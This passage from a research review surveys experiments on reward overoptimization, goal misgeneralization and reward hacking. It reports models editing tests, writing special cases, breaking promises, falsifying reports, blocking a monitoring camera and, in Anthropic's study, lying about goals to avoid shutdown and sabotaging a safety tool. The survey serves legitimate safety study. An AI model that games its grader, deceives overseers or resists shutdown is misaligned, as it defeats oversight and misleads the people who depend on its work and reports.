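Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, based on a larger version of their experiment. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranges from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers tried values of n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score.

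The peak rose very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were strictly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would increase it by only about 40 percent. For the smallest proxy, this rule explained 99 percent of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80 percent for a square-root rule and 57 percent for a straight line. A plain logarithm also explained 99 percent, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form. The pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the judgements.

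The paper also proves a limit for a simplified model of the problem:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true quality among answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. To make use of twice the KL divergence, developers would need to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

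The limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so better credit assignment cannot overcome it. A more precise optimizer may reach a given K sooner, but it gains no more information about what people want. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, whereas real reward models are useful because they generalize between answers. The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem, but they tested only best-of-n and an idealized reweighting of sampled answers. They did not include training a language model with policy gradients, so the study shows the effects of data and optimization pressure but does not test precision.

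### More capable agents and sudden changes

Making the agent more capable also increases the optimization pressure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured their performance by a true one. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, increasing it by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

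In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents got larger. In four of those five, it dropped sharply at a particular size, where the agents switched to a different strategy. In one traffic task, self-driving cars joined a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Small networks slowed the motorway traffic slightly to let the cars in. Larger ones stopped the joining cars so that the far more numerous cars on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the joining cars were stuck.

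The other abrupt change outside the traffic tasks occurred in the pandemic simulation, where the proxy counted health and economic harms but ignored political ones. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before clear signs of infection, and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Whether this is a failure is more debatable, because it depends on how much weight one gives to public anger at early restrictions.

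Larger agents did not always do worse. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive without shooting, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more of both rewards. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

Pan and colleagues also varied other abilities. In another version of Riverraid, more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration reduced the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same, so the proxy reward alone would not have revealed the problem.

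These experiments did not change the precision of the gradient. Even the effect of optimization pressure is hard to separate from the effect of ability, because a larger network can represent strategies that a smaller one cannot and may also learn faster. Optimists rely on developers noticing errors in time, but developers watching a smooth trend among small agents would have had little warning of the abrupt changes here. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller agent. Each detector they describe scored below 60 percent on at least one task, on a scale where guessing scores 50.

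Their results differ from those of Gao and colleagues, who saw no extra overoptimization in a larger language model. But Gao and colleagues increased the model's size only fivefold and started from models that had already learned to follow instructions. More recent work, including Rogero's report, has not settled how capability affects the frequency of cheating. Wang and colleagues argue that methods of cheating escalate as models improve, from padding answers and flattering users to rewriting tests and tampering with logs. This ordering is plausible, but it is based on an interpretation of many separate cases rather than a measured curve like those for reward models.

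Liu and colleagues investigated whether changing the objective can make strong optimization safer. Their method still optimizes hard, but it allows for errors in the proxy by training the agent to do well under the worst reward that fits the proxy's assumed correlation with the true one. In five environments, it achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalized distance from the starting policy, partly because it optimizes the worst case directly. It also gave higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations.

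### Sending the reward's gradient through a picture

Image generators allow a more direct test of precision. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing a little at a time, often in 50 steps. A picture consists of continuous numbers, unlike the discrete tokens of a language model. If the grader is a neural network, researchers can therefore use the chain rule to calculate the gradient of its score with respect to the generator's parameters, working back through the picture and every denoising step. They can train the same generator on the same grader with either this gradient or an estimated one.

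*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced the estimated version, called DDPO. It uses a policy gradient and treats each denoising step as an action. The score of the finished picture multiplies every step's contribution to the gradient, much as a language model's final score multiplies every token's contribution. DDPO needs only the score, so it also works with graders that have no derivative. Black and colleagues used it, for example, to train a generator to make pictures with small file sizes.

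*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces DRaFT, a method that backpropagates through the grader and the denoising steps. The paper compares DRaFT with DDPO on 45 prompts, each an animal's name. The grader was a network that predicts how people would rate a picture's beauty from 1 to 10. DDPO reached a score of 7.4 after 50,000 pictures had been graded. The paper reports that DRaFT maximized this score more than 200 times as fast.

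Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, made a similar comparison with a method called AlignProp. They trained on some animals and tested on others, using the same beauty score. After 100 passes through the training prompts, the results were:

| Generator | Training animals | New animals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.73 | 5.64 |
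| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

On another score, which predicts people's choices between pictures, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach a level that took DDPO about 23 hours on the same hardware. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) concludes more generally that training with calculated gradients is clearly faster and often leads to better final performance.

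The faster methods also caused problems in experiments by Clark and colleagues. Pictures improved at first, but the generators eventually produced nearly the same high-scoring picture every time. Randomly turning off up to 95 percent of the grader's units did not prevent this. When they trained a generator for too long to make pictures that were hard to compress, it filled them with harsh texture and drew an octopus with more than eight arms. Another generator, trained with a preference score as the reward, added rich detail even when the prompt called for a simple drawing.

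Policy gradients can also reduce the variety of a generator's outputs. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) addresses this problem in generators trained with the same approach as DDPO. A loss of variety under DRaFT is therefore not enough to show that exact credit creates a new kind of failure.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained image generators on the preference score with DDPO and with AlignProp, the more precise method, and asked people to compare the pictures. People preferred the quality of AlignProp's pictures 82 percent of the time and judged them the better match to the prompt 64 percent of the time. Over that range, the proxy was good enough that optimizing it harder improved the pictures by human standards. AlignProp included a safeguard against collapse, so these ratings do not describe unrestricted optimization.

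Clark and colleagues trained a generator on one grader's preference score and tested it on another's. The original generator's test score was 0.270. Training on the test score itself raised it to 0.347, but training on the other score raised it only to 0.288, less than a quarter of the gain. This suggests that much of what a generator learns from a grader is specific to that grader. Both graders started from the same type of image model, so the improvement might be even smaller under a more independent grader.

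These studies come closer than the others to isolating precision because they keep the grader and the type of generator the same. But the more precise methods also reached higher scores in less time. Neither study had people compare pictures from DRaFT or AlignProp with pictures from DDPO at the same proxy score or the same distance from the original generator.

### When the exact gradient did worse

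Clark and colleagues also varied how far back the gradient travelled. Passing it through all 50 denoising steps gives the exact gradient for a sampled picture. A shorter path ignores how the parameters affected the earlier steps, so it is only an approximation. They trained each version for the same number of updates and measured the preference score on new prompts:

| Denoising steps included in the gradient | Preference score |
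|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.270 |
| 1 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 0.350 |
| 10 | 0.343 |
| 30 | 0.312 |
| 50 | 0.303 |

The exact gradient gave the smallest improvement of the five. Backpropagation through a long chain of steps multiplies many derivatives together, and the product can become enormous. Clipping the gradients tightly reduced the difference in performance but did not eliminate it. The approximations also differed from the exact gradient in direction, and once the path was longer than 30 steps, its gradient was almost at right angles to the one-step gradient. Another method, which relied partly on a learned estimate of the reward, also outperformed the exact gradient.

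An update can therefore be exact at the current parameters and still be a poor guide to a useful step. This is a failure of the improvement link, between the gradient and a rising score, rather than a case of a network following a bad score too well.

When Prabhudesai and colleagues backpropagated through the whole chain, their generator collapsed within two passes through the training prompts and produced the same picture for every prompt. They attributed this to overoptimization, but the same unstable gradients might explain some of it. They solved the problem by backpropagating through a random number of steps, from 0 to 50, at each update. This gave a preference score of 3.30, compared with 2.91 for a fixed length of 1 step and 3.14 for 10 steps. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, got good results from a single step. The methods differed in several details, and it is not clear which difference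 explains the disagreement.

Clark and colleagues compared three remedies: stopping early, adding a KL penalty and shrinking the learned changes towards zero after training. All three limited how far the model moved from its starting point, rather than the precision of the gradient. Shrinking the changes was easy because DRaFT leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small set of additions to them. It also worked best, judged by how well training on one preference score carried over to the other. Developers can therefore use a precise gradient and still limit how much it changes the model.

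### Credit across the steps of a task

Researchers have changed which steps of a language model's solution receive credit. Process reward models are graders that score each step of a solution as well as the result. *Stop Summation* (2025) examines how to combine those scores. The standard rule in reinforcement learning credits a step with the sum of its own reward and the rewards that follow, usually with later ones counting for less. The alternative is to credit the step with the lowest of those rewards.

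Suppose three steps in a solution score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Ignoring any discount for later steps, the sum is 2.0 and the minimum is 0.2. Adding two padding steps that each score 0.9 would raise the sum to 3.8 but leave the minimum at 0.2. In the experiments, training with the sum collapsed almost at once because models learned to produce steps that the grader scored highly. Training with the minimum matched the results of training on checked final answers in about 30 percent as many training steps. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the data further reduced exploitation of the grader.

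The two versions had equally detailed scores but combined them differently. This changed the objective rather than its precision in the ordinary sense, because maximizing a sum is a different problem from maximizing a minimum. The result suggests that finer credit is not automatically more faithful. Scoring each step separately gives the model more scores to exploit as well as more information.

*MONA* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stops credit from passing back to earlier steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible, including any that interfered with the grader. MONA trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's opinion of how promising the action looks. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program and was rewarded if it passed them. Ordinary training taught the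 model to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA avoided this because the model's choice of tests earned no credit when the program later passed them. In a simulated grid, MONA also kept an agent from learning to block a camera meant to monitor its work.

This is the best evidence that how far back credit reaches can change what a model learns, not only how quickly it learns. The exploit took two steps, and ordinary training could reinforce the first only because it passed credit back from the second. However, MONA also changed the reward by adding the overseer's opinion. MONA does not prevent single-step cheating, and a model trained with it may miss good plans whose value the overseer cannot see.

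*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) uses much coarser credit. Its method adds random noise to a language model's parameters to make slightly altered copies, scores each copy as a whole, and moves the original towards the copies that did well, without backpropagation. One task rewarded short answers without checking whether they were any good. Without a KL penalty, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short nonsense, but evolution strategies did not. One possible reason is that a whole neighbourhood of altered models has to score well, which may rule out fragile exploits. The experiment is suggestive, but it changed the entire search method, not just the precision of the credit, and it used a simple task in which a mild preference for brevity could satisfy the reward.

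### Worse, or only sooner

When two methods follow the same route through the same behaviours, precision changes only the speed. Suppose one method moves the three-answer model forward by 0.037 units of optimization per step and a faster one by 0.2. After 100 steps, the slower method has reached t = 3.7, where 77 percent of answers are honest, and the faster one has reached t = 20, where only 14 percent are. The faster method also passed through 77 percent, after about 18 steps, and a developer checking true quality could have stopped it there.

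Most of the evidence on preference scores fits this account. Best-of-n and PPO gave fairly similar true value for the same proxy score, and DRaFT's images improved before they collapsed. A difference only in speed can still be harmful in practice. A method that is 200 times as fast leaves developers less time to notice when true quality peaks, and those who can't measure true quality won't know when they have passed the peak.

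Optimization methods do not always exploit a flawed reward in the same way. Clark and colleagues trained an image generator, given prompts such as "mouse", to produce pictures that a classifier would label "cat". Guided by the classifier's derivative with respect to each pixel, the generator added cat-like textures and left the animals' shapes mostly unchanged. A policy gradient might eventually find the same exploit, but only by sampling it. If an exploit is too rare for sampling to find in any practical amount of training, a precise gradient can cause a failure that would not otherwise have occurred, rather than just making it happen sooner. Nobody has yet shown how often this happens with the rewards developers use.

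A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same flawed reward, adding a different, controlled amount of noise to the exact gradient for each copy. Researchers would then compare the copies' true quality at equal proxy scores, and again at equal distances from the starting model. If true quality matched in both comparisons, precision would affect only the speed of optimization. If the low-noise copies did worse at the same proxy score, precise credit would be making their behaviour worse.

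## Experiments on what trained models learn to pursue

Comparing models at equal scores shows how well they behave on the scored tasks, but not what they have learned to pursue, because different aims can produce identical behaviour on those tasks. Researchers have therefore created new situations in which different aims lead to different behaviour. In some of these experiments the reward was correct, so a faulty score cannot explain what went wrong.

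### A coin that never moved

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still coped with the enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

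The reward measured exactly what the researchers wanted, but in training, running right earned it as reliably as seeking the coin and was probably easier to learn. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent's pull towards a spot is w₁·r + w₂·c, where r signals that the spot is further right and c signals that it holds the coin. Both weights start at zero. If r has a strength of 1 and c has a strength of only 0.1 because it depends on a few pixels, the gradient for w₁ is ten times the gradient for w₂. The larger weight also multiplies the stronger signal, so 99 percent of the learned pull comes from running right, even though the gradient is exact throughout.

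Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute of this kind when it relies on simpler features than the intended goal or provides more frequent feedback. Trinh and Nguyen (2024) later studied the same game in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* and found signs that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin at all.

Two parts of the CoinRun agent learned different unintended goals. One part chose actions, and the other, called the critic, estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value reaching the wall, while the part that chose actions had learned to move right.

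Success rates can hide this by making an agent seem to have partly learned the goal. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the coin in 59 percent of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent, and the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Most of the successes probably came from running into the coin by accident.

Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved what the agents learned, because running right no longer always earned the reward. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. More variety was needed in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, where an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right corner had learned to go to that corner. When they retrained agents with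 the cheese scattered around the corner, the agents kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though location was an imperfect guide. Varying the training levels helps, but the amount of variation needed depends on the task, and the designer has to know which feature to vary.

### Honest answers with suspect reasoning

The CoinRun agents failed only after the researchers changed the game. Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, made a language model cheat more on the same kind of task it had trained on, using only honest answers:

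1. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems with a few tests, one of which had a wrong expected result. Code could pass that test only by treating its input as a special case, which they counted as a hack.
2. They collected answers under an instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. The model hacked 28 percent of the time.
3. They sampled ten answers to each problem and discarded the hacks. A check by hand caught two or three that an AI judge had missed, and 146 honest answers remained.
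4. They trained the model on these answers with the instruction removed.

On new problems of the same kind, the trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. A copy trained on its own honest answers, with the prompt unchanged, hacked less often.

The reasoning before each answer probably explains this. Half of these passages mentioned the tests, 32 percent stated an intention to pass them, and 20 percent noted that a test was wrong. Some discussed a workaround, although the final code was correct. Training made every token of these passages more likely, so the model learned to think about passing tests when nobody had asked it to.

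This was supervised training, so the gradient was exact, but the labels were perfect only for the final answers. The loss also trained the model to copy the reasoning, and nobody had checked whether it was worth copying.

The effect depended on the starting model. Training other OpenAI models on the same answers increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot. A model whose reasoning already covers beating the tests has little to learn from the reasoning in these answers, so their honest endings may matter more. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than standard training did.

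The explanation needs a more direct test. Readers of the post suggested training on the answers alone, without the reasoning, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed this would be valuable. Another reader suspected that keeping only honest answers favoured problems where hacking is so awkward that models rarely go further than discussing it. Taking ten samples per problem reduces this bias but may not remove it.

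Turner, who had argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, suggested the experiment and sees the result as evidence for that view. One commenter objected that gradient updates make whichever change most easily raises the probability of the rewarded text, which may not strengthen the computation that produced it. The objection is correct in principle, but the experiment can't settle whether it applies here, because the suspect reasoning was part of the text the model was learning to produce.

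Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry that even a grader that catches every hack might not be enough if another part of training leads a model to think about hacking more often.

### Permission to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate rewards, then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments. As they expected, the model learned to cheat.

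They then tested the model for misbehaviour that they had never trained, and found deception, sabotage and cooperation with imaginary criminals. When they asked about its goals, it wrote in its private reasoning that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that admitting this would get it shut down, so it gave a false, harmless answer about wanting to help people. When they asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment.

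After further training on human feedback, the model behaved well in ordinary conversation but was still misaligned in programming tasks, so conversation was a poor test of what it would do elsewhere.

A different remedy, inoculation prompting, left the reward alone and changed the training instructions to explicitly allow reward hacking. Models trained this way still learned to hack, but showed much less deception and sabotage. Strict warnings against hacking instead produced far more misalignment. Anthropic's explanation is that a model with permission to hack doesn't learn to associate hacking with other kinds of wrongdoing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses the technique when training Claude, as a safeguard against hacks that nobody notices.

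The same reward for the same cheating led to very different behaviour under different instructions, so the experiment is strong evidence about what happens once a model has found a hack. It doesn't show how readily a model finds hacks by itself, because the researchers supplied the hints.

### One reward, three lessons

The policy-gradient formula allows for this, because the gradient of log π(y|x) depends on both the prompt x and the response y. Changing the instruction changes which parameter changes would make the rewarded response more likely, even if the response and its reward stay the same.

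For example, suppose a model has two parameters, a for its general tendency to cheat and b for its tendency to follow instructions about cheating. Its log-odds of cheating are a + b·s, where s is 1 if the instructions allow cheating, −1 if they forbid it and 0 if they don't mention it. The model starts with a = −4 and b = 4, so it cheats about 2 percent of the time without instructions and half the time with permission. Training then rewards cheating until the model cheats 98 percent of the time (log-odds of 4).

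| Instruction during training | Cheating at the end of training | Final a | Final b | Cheating later, without any instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 98% | −2 | 6 | 12% |
| Not mentioned | 98% | 4 | 4 | 98% |
| Forbidden | 98% | 2 | −2 | 88% |

With permission, the log-odds only have to rise from 0 to 4. The gradient divides that rise equally between a and b, so a, the general tendency, grows by only 2. Without any mention of cheating, all of the rise in log-odds has to come from a. Under a ban, the model gets its reward by acting against the instruction, so b turns negative. The model has then learned to disobey as well as to cheat, which may partly explain why strict warnings did so much harm in Anthropic's experiment.

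All three models earn the same reward, and each followed an exact gradient. Their later behaviour depends on the prompts they were trained on and the tendencies they started with. A real network has billions of parameters instead of two, so it can earn the same reward in many more ways.

Inoculation is an incomplete cure, perhaps because the general tendency still rises, as it did from −4 to −2 in the arithmetic above. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) caution in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that inoculation can still lead to undesirable generalization.

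### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Their own study, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, concerns a learned behaviour that more varied training may not remove. A few levels with the coin in an unusual place helped the CoinRun agents because running to the right earned no reward there. No similar training task can expose a model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, because that behaviour earns the reward in every task.

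The researchers call this behaviour reward-seeking and define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A high score alone does not make a model a reward-seeker. The boat that circled in the lagoon was hacking its reward, but it does not count because it had no beliefs about a grader. Conversely, a reward-seeker may behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

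Researchers can look for reward-seeking by revealing the grader's preference in the prompt. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But models often suspect that such a prompt is a test, and some then side with the user because they think an evaluator wants them to. This would make a reward-seeker look faithful.

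Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated articles, memos, textbooks and other documents describing an imaginary world in which a grader rewards a certain style of Python code, and trained the models to predict the text. The documents described the style the grader rewarded but never showed an AI model adopting it, because the trained models might simply have imitated that example.

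Teaching a model a single belief gave ambiguous results. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required a certain style. It adopted the style because it concluded that the leadership must want the law obeyed. A model might similarly reason that users probably like whatever style the grader likes.

To rule this out, the researchers set two authorities against each other. They trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader prefers style f and users prefer the opposite, and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, half for each authority. The grader gap compares how often the copies use style f:

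gap = R(grader wants f, users want not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, users want f)

R is the share of a copy's programs that use the style f. If the first copy uses f in 90 percent of its programs and the second in 40 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users over the grader has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

For most comparisons, the researchers subtract log-odds instead of percentages, because a rate close to 0 or 100 percent can't move much closer to that limit. A rise from 50 to 59 percent multiplies the odds by about 1.4, whereas a rise from 90 to 99 percent multiplies them by 11.

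### A rising gap during o3's training

OpenAI supplied four checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive stages of training) from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, one of its reasoning models. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

The team tested three style choices that make little difference to quality, such as single or double quotation marks. They compared four authorities in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, the fictional European law. For these comparisons, they trained 36 copies of each checkpoint and then had them write code in 14 tests.

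Averaged over the tests, the gap between the grader and each of the other authorities grew during training. In all three cases, the estimated probability that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first rounded to 100 percent. The gaps among the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but doubtful on a set of longer programming exercises. In a test that combined code with ethical dilemmas, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

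The strongest alternative explanation is that later checkpoints are better at recalling what they read. On ten of the tests, the share of their longest reasoning passages that mentioned the taught preferences rose from about 1 percent at the first checkpoint to 11 percent at the last. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, and the gap still grew. However, this excluded nearly all of the first checkpoint's answers on those ten tests, which weakens the check. The researchers also found the same trend among answers with reasoning of similar length.

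They did not rule out that a better programmer associates code style with graders more readily than with users. They could test this by comparing a grader with Python's official style guide, but have not yet done so. The trend also comes from a single training run of one model.

### Promises and falsified reports

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. Each copy then faced a programming task that required a restricted tool, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool.

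| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its word, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway. The researchers hand-picked this transcript, but it makes the conflict explicit.

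The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted completion changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises, while learning that only the leadership wanted honesty had almost no effect. This is both useful and worrying for developers, since the model can keep its word but does so mainly when it believes the grader will reward it.

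In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports to a regulator. The gap was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one, so the result isn't specific to the details of the promise. However, it does depend on the checkpoints having had no safety training, and the study did not test the version of o3 that OpenAI released.

### Checks on models with known habits

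To test the measurement on models whose aims were already known, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose parameters OpenAI has published. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly favoured the authority each copy was trained to please. But on three other tests, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader, but the failure also shows that the method can miss a preference it is meant to detect.

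They had no part in training the models for the next check. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to produce two reward hackers, which learned to edit the tests instead of solving the programming problems. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for one style choice was:

| Model | Original | Reward hacker |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

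Redwood Research had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack more strongly than Kimi K2.5, and the measured gaps are consistent with this. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the reward hackers' greater interest in the grader's coding preferences suggests that they had learned something more general than one trick. A model that had learned only to skip difficult tests, for example, would be a reward hacker without having any view of what its grader prefers.

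Reading the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Afterwards, the gpt-oss-120b hacker edited test files in only 2 percent of attempts at a task designed to invite hacking, no more often than the original model. But it still hacked in another way, satisfying an impossible test 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for the original, usually by writing a special case into its program.

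The beliefs themselves are a further limitation. One is that OpenAI's leadership considers double quotation marks a matter of core values, which is odd enough that a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the idea. On complicated tasks, the models often did not mention what they had learned, even though they could recall it when asked. A small gap could therefore mean either that a model is not a reward-seeker or that the documents did not work. Large gaps are more informative, especially where they change between checkpoints trained on the same documents.

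### Predicting the verdict before exploiting it

The o3 study compares a few points in one long training run. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) followed smaller models closely while they learned to hack. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open model trained to write code. It earned a reward for the share of tests its program passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, which passes any test that checks whether the answer equals the expected one. A complete set of tests, not used in training, measured real success.

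The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86 percent. On the complete tests it reached 49 percent at about step 100, then fell to 12 percent.

At each stage, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it and, if so, what loophole it used. Two other AI models rated the answers. Abilities passed the researchers' threshold in this order:

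| Training step | What passed the threshold |
|---|---|
| 27 | Judging whether a program is correct |
| 47 | Predicting whether the tests will accept it |
| 103 | Explaining how to exploit the tests |
| 164 | Sustained hacking in the model's own programs |

The model could therefore predict the grader's verdict more than a hundred steps before it regularly exploited the grader. In its comments at step 40, it defended 82 percent of hacked programs as correct solutions. By step 200 it defended only 14 percent and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. The model appeared to misunderstand the task when it started hacking, but it kept hacking after it could explain the mistake.

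The model's answers to these questions helped to forecast its later behaviour, although predicting a verdict is not misbehaviour and an honest programmer also benefits from knowing what the tests check. Checkpoints that scored high on all three abilities but hacked less than 5 percent of the time were hacking 37 percent of the time twenty steps later, compared with 25 percent for checkpoints that scored low but already hacked 15 to 30 percent of the time.

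The researchers also looked for these abilities in the network's internal activity, the numbers it calculates while processing text. Removing the patterns associated with all three cut hacking by 26 percentage points and barely affected ordinary programming ability, but more programs then failed the tests outright. This is better evidence than the forecast alone that the abilities play a causal role in hacking.

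Correcting the reward changed the model's behaviour much faster than it changed what the model could predict. At about step 180, when 40 percent of the model's programs were hacks, the researchers switched one copy of the model to the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the combined score for the three abilities hardly moved. When the researchers brought back the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

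A model that has learned how to fool the tests loses no reward unless it does so. Training with the corrected reward therefore creates little pressure to remove this knowledge, as with a plan that stays dormant during training.

Beigi and colleagues trained seven open models from three families, but only on programming problems with loopholes the researchers knew about. It is an open question whether the same order would appear with a human grader, whose verdicts are harder to predict.

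### Approval as an end or a means

These experiments don't show why a model follows its grader. It might pursue approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding changes to its parameters. Højmark and colleagues deliberately include both motives in their definition, and both would produce the same grader gap.

The difference would matter once the grader lost its influence. A model that wants approval as a means would no longer have a reason to behave well. One that values approval itself would have nothing to guide it when no grader was present, and in an extreme case might try to take control of the reward process. The rising gap fits Cotra's prediction that models will learn to do whatever the grader rates highly, but it is less direct evidence about Turner's prediction, which concerns only whether a model values reward itself.

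A variation on the same method might separate the two motives. Researchers could teach two copies of a model the same beliefs about what the grader rewards, then teach one copy that the grader's scores will shape future versions of the model and the other that nobody will use the scores. If the model wants approval as a means, the second copy should follow the grader less closely than the first, but if it values approval for its own sake, both copies should behave the same.

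The two motives may not always be separate, because training can turn a means into something a model pursues for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed this ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect keys even when there were no chests left to use them on.

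## Experiments that use training to correct behaviour

Once developers have identified a fault, they can use exact credit assignment to correct it. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels was enough to change what the agents learned. Backpropagation computed which parameters to change, so nobody had to find where in the network the habit of running right was stored. Results like this are the optimists' best experimental evidence.

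Training against a detected fault can also teach a model to satisfy the detector while keeping the fault. Held-out tests and repaired rewards can distinguish this from a real correction. A held-out test is not used in training, so a model that has only learned to satisfy the detector is unlikely to do much better on it. A repaired reward stops the fault from earning reward, whether or not anyone detects it, as when Beigi and colleagues switched to a complete set of tests. Both methods require somebody to know what to test or repair.

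### Choosing which parameters learn from which data

In ordinary training, each example updates every parameter that affected its loss. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict those updates, so that designers decide which part of a network learns from which data. The network computes its outputs as usual. The change is in the backward pass, where the chain rule gets an extra factor, α, for each connection:

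routed rate for v = Σᵤ α(v, u) × (routed rate for u) × ∂u/∂v

The sum covers every operation u that uses the output of v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If α is 0 for some connection and example, no credit from that example flows back through that connection. Designers usually set these factors for a few layers and a few broad categories of data. The resulting update uses the same parameter-by-parameter calculation as backpropagation, but it deliberately differs from the gradient of the loss.

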